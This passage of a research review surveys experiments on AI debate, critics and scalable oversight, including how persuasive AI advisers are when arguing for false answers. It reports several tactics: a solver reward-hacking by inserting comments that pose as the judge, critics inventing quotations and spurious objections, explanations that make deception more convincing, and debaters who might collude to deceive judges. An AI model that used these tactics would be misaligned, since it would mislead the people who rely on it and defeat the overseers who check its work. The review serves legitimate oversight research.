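Feedback taught students to distrust the bad adviser. But, as with any track record, it also made them more vulnerable to an adviser who told the truth four times and then argued for a falsehood. Without feedback, an adviser's bad record made no significant difference.

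Students had some ability to recognise the truth. In the earlier conversations without feedback, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. There was no such difference when the adviser gave one-line answers, so hearing its reasons seems to have helped. The difference also disappeared on questions where students had little confidence, perhaps because they knew too little to spot a bad argument.

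In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 63 percent when arguing for a false one. Human advisers succeeded 65 and 33 percent of the time. Half of the participants had started with the right answer, so these figures imply that accuracy rose from 50 to about 58 percent with GPT-5 and to 66 percent with a human adviser. GPT-5 was more persuasive but apparently less useful, because it was much better at defending false answers. The difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

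Human advisers were least convincing when they argued for a false answer they had rejected, succeeding 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for false answers they had initially believed. Listeners may therefore find sincere mistakes harder to resist than lies, though the advisers may also have struggled to find arguments for answers they knew were wrong.

### Signs of deception and lost doubt

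In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned that their AI adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or someone had told it to mislead them. They thought the two explanations were about equally likely.

AI systems may leave clearer signs of lying than people do. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two AI agents, knowing that one of them had permission to deceive. They identified the deceiver 56.6 percent of the time, not much better than people do with human liars. A simple rule based on the agents' language was right 75.6 percent of the time, because the deceiver tended to be briefer, less helpful and more hesitant. But this evidence comes from a three-day pilot of one game, and training could remove these signs. Claude's messages in the quiz showed the opposite pattern, being long and confident, so a player who learned this rule might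 trust the wrong adviser elsewhere.

Explanations can make deception more effective. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, explained why news headlines were true or false. The 1,192 participants found its deceptive explanations more convincing than its honest ones. The study measured belief in the headlines. A fluent explanation can also stop people from admitting that they don't know something.

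Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions about obscure visual details in films that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI were right 28 percent of the time and reported average confidence of 30 out of 100. People who could consult the model were right 10 percent of the time, with average confidence of 76. They said "I don't know" to 1 percent of questions, compared with 17 percent without AI. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised accuracy with AI to only 17 percent. Because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong, the results don't measure the usual effect of AI advice, but they do show that a judge can lose the doubt that would have led her to seek help.

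### Do warnings help?

A warning may not be enough to protect people, since participants in several of these experiments had already received one. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, and Jones and colleagues told people that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labeling policy messages as AI-written had no meaningful effect on how persuasive they were. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read warnings about AI flattery changed their opinion of the system but were just as influenced by its advice.

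A warning about persuasion did better in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI system tried to change people's political views. Telling people beforehand that such systems can have a motive to persuade, and may present one side selectively, reduced the change in their views by about 48 percent. Telling them which way the system would argue added no significant protection. But the political questions had no agreed right answer, so the reduction can't show that people's judgment improved. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning without also making them reject accurate AI.

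An experiment in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) measured accuracy and compared general warnings with warnings tailored to the AI's answers, which sometimes contained made-up information.

| Amount of made-up information | No warning: percent correct | General warning: percent correct | Tailored warning: percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Low | 64 | 81 | 89 |
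| High | 56 | 69 | 81 |

Tailored warnings improved accuracy when the AI was wrong without reducing it when the AI was right, which suggests that they helped people tell wrong answers from right ones rather than just making them doubt the AI more in general. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also describes cues about where AI tends to fail as promising, but notes that the evidence is limited. It adds that nearly all studies measure whether people relied on the AI, and few measure whether they doubted an answer or tried to check it.

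Tailoring a warning requires some idea of where the adviser is likely to be wrong. Software might flag made-up facts by comparing the answer with its sources. Tailoring would be much harder if the adviser misled with accurate quotations, or if only the adviser understood the subject.

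## Weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges

Testing a debate format on many kinds of questions takes more verdicts than researchers can afford to collect from people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions for their study of unfamiliar science. Kenton and colleagues made about five million requests to AI models for their 2024 comparison of ways to supervise AI. They used weaker models in place of human judges because this was cheaper and let them test changes faster. Training a model by rewarding it for winning debates takes even more verdicts, because each practice debate needs one.

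The questions usually come from tests with an answer key, so researchers can score every verdict. But using a weaker model as the judge assumes that the gap in ability between it and a stronger model is roughly like the gap between a person and a future AI system, and that the same arguments mislead weaker models and people. People and AI models responded differently to the same science debates, which is a reason to doubt this.

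### Nine sets of questions

In the main tests by Kenton and colleagues, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, argued, and either the same model or one of three weaker ones judged. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but debate improved on their unaided answers mainly when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

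The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. So even if a lie is easy to refute, the judge still has to recognise the refutation. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

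Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to AI models because developers train them mostly to answer questions. If so, practice might make the models better judges.

They also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it thought was right. On questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84 percent of the time. Judges who heard only this model tended to accept its answer whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. Because the model was usually right, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, and the weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate.

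### When a critic helps

Accepting a wrong answer may do more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue that it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In their 2026 experiments, one model wrote a solution and argued for it, another copy critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, as Recchia and colleagues had recommended, in which the judge heard only from the model that had written the solution.

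The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters' advantage was skill rather than hidden information. That advantage was sometimes large. On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent.

Because most solutions were correct, the researchers used a score called macro-F1 instead of percent correct. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", it combines precision (how often the judge is right when giving that verdict) with recall (how many of the solutions that deserve the verdict receive it):

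F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all gets 74 percent right but has a macro-F1 of 42 percent.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Right verdicts in which the judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
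| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99, 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88, 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100, 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (n.s.) | 82, 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (n.s.) | 67, 53 |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

Macro-F1 can change when only the judge's bias changes. In the example above, a judge who flips a coin scores 47 percent, five points more than one who accepts everything, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. But in the three successful pairings, debate increased judges' sensitivity. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before.

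In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the criticism. The successful judges also worked through the problem themselves. Judges in the other two pairings did this less often when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its criticism instead of checking it.

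Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. A random ranking would put the three successful pairings in the top three places one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered more than one explanation before settling on this one. The two conditions also held or failed together, so we can't tell from the results which matters more. The successful pairings included the most capable models, which may be the real reason they succeeded.

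Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full exchange on 94 to 99 percent of verdicts. One independent critique may therefore substitute for a debate while using less compute, at least when developers only need a verdict on an existing answer.

Researchers disagree about whether this format tests deception. Nobody told the critic to mislead the judge, and some see the arrangement as an elaborate way of grading answers rather than a debate. Elasky and colleagues reply that forcing a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong makes consultancy look artificially bad. That is a fair point about the comparison, but the experiment still mainly tests whether a critic helps catch a stronger model's honest mistakes. In the successful pairings, the judge followed the critic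 closely enough to score within three points of the critic's own score, so the judge might also follow a dishonest critic.

### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only told existing models to argue.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate about stories the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human decisions from two of the earlier story experiments. The judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no similar gain.

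Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultant seemed to quote fewer, and 98 percent of the material quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' success with this judge closely predicted their success with another model, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, possibly because the consultant had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

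Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other:

| What the judge read | Accuracy across training (percent) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72 |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for both answers. This judge was just as accurate when the debates had no rebuttals, so rebuttals apparently helped it little.

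In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task as intended. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The solver received more reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received more when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

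Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had peaked at 72.6 percent and begun to fall. It had learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A solver trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap:

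(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't stop training at the right time.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

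The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it gained nothing by agreeing. When they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply then improved the judge's verdicts, even though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. So rebuttals may help more when a judge can't work out the answer alone.

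Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems. In that experiment, the solver's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that this solver could already do most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Even so, the experiment shows that training can produce better answers while making the judge less reliable. A developer who only wants a better solver might accept this, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on the judge's verdict.

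An honest critic may also have trouble convincing a judge of the truth. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion.

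As a substitute for training, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then used the judge's scores to select the most persuasive ones. On ten coding problems, selecting solutions that the judge scored highly lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no reliable difference. This fits the finding that an ordinary critique provides most of the benefit, but the main tests covered only 28 questions, and the group could not rule out small gains from selecting critiques.

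### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning, as in chess. If the overseer is rated d points below its opponent in a particular game, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

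A player rated 400 points below its opponent has a 9 percent chance of winning. General ability helps more in some games than in others, so the researchers estimated how ratings in four games rise with it. For a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding deliberately hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent for preventing a simulated AI escape. The estimates fell further for stronger systems.

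Given these figures, the overseer can bridge the gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each have an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the overall chance is only 64 percent.

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so debate's figure is less impressive than it looks beside the much worse figures for the others. More encouragingly, debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose, while judges' ratings improved. Engels and colleagues expected the flat ratings because the debaters compete with each other. They assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

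A judge's own ability may matter more than the gap between its ability and that of the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, using judges of varying quality and no critic. Across 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69). Even a relatively strong judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what would happen if only the gap mattered. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of ability from that of the gap, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

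### Which results should apply to people

Human judges should also need a critic who is better than they are at spotting wrong answers, because one who isn't can't improve their judgment much. But to find out whether a critic is better, they would need questions with known answers. A second advocate should help human judges too. They also did better with debate than with consultancy in the story experiments, and Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make a lone model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

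The specific tricks are less likely to transfer to human judges. A person would probably notice comments in a solution that pose as her own verdict. But she might be more vulnerable to long arguments, because she would tire of checking them. Early in the solver's training without a critic, the judge wrote about 3,000 words on each solution, which few people would do.

I am also cautious about concluding that people don't need rebuttals. A capable AI judge can test the code or puzzle itself once a critic points to a problem, but a non-programmer may not understand the criticism until the other side has answered it and the critic has explained why that answer fails.

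Developers may not always need these results to transfer to human judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next, which is close to what these experiments tested. People would still have to decide whether to trust the judge. An inexpensive check would be to show people saved debates from the start and end of training. If the model judge remained accurate on the later debates but people became less accurate, the debaters would have learned to mislead people in ways that the model judge's accuracy would not reveal.
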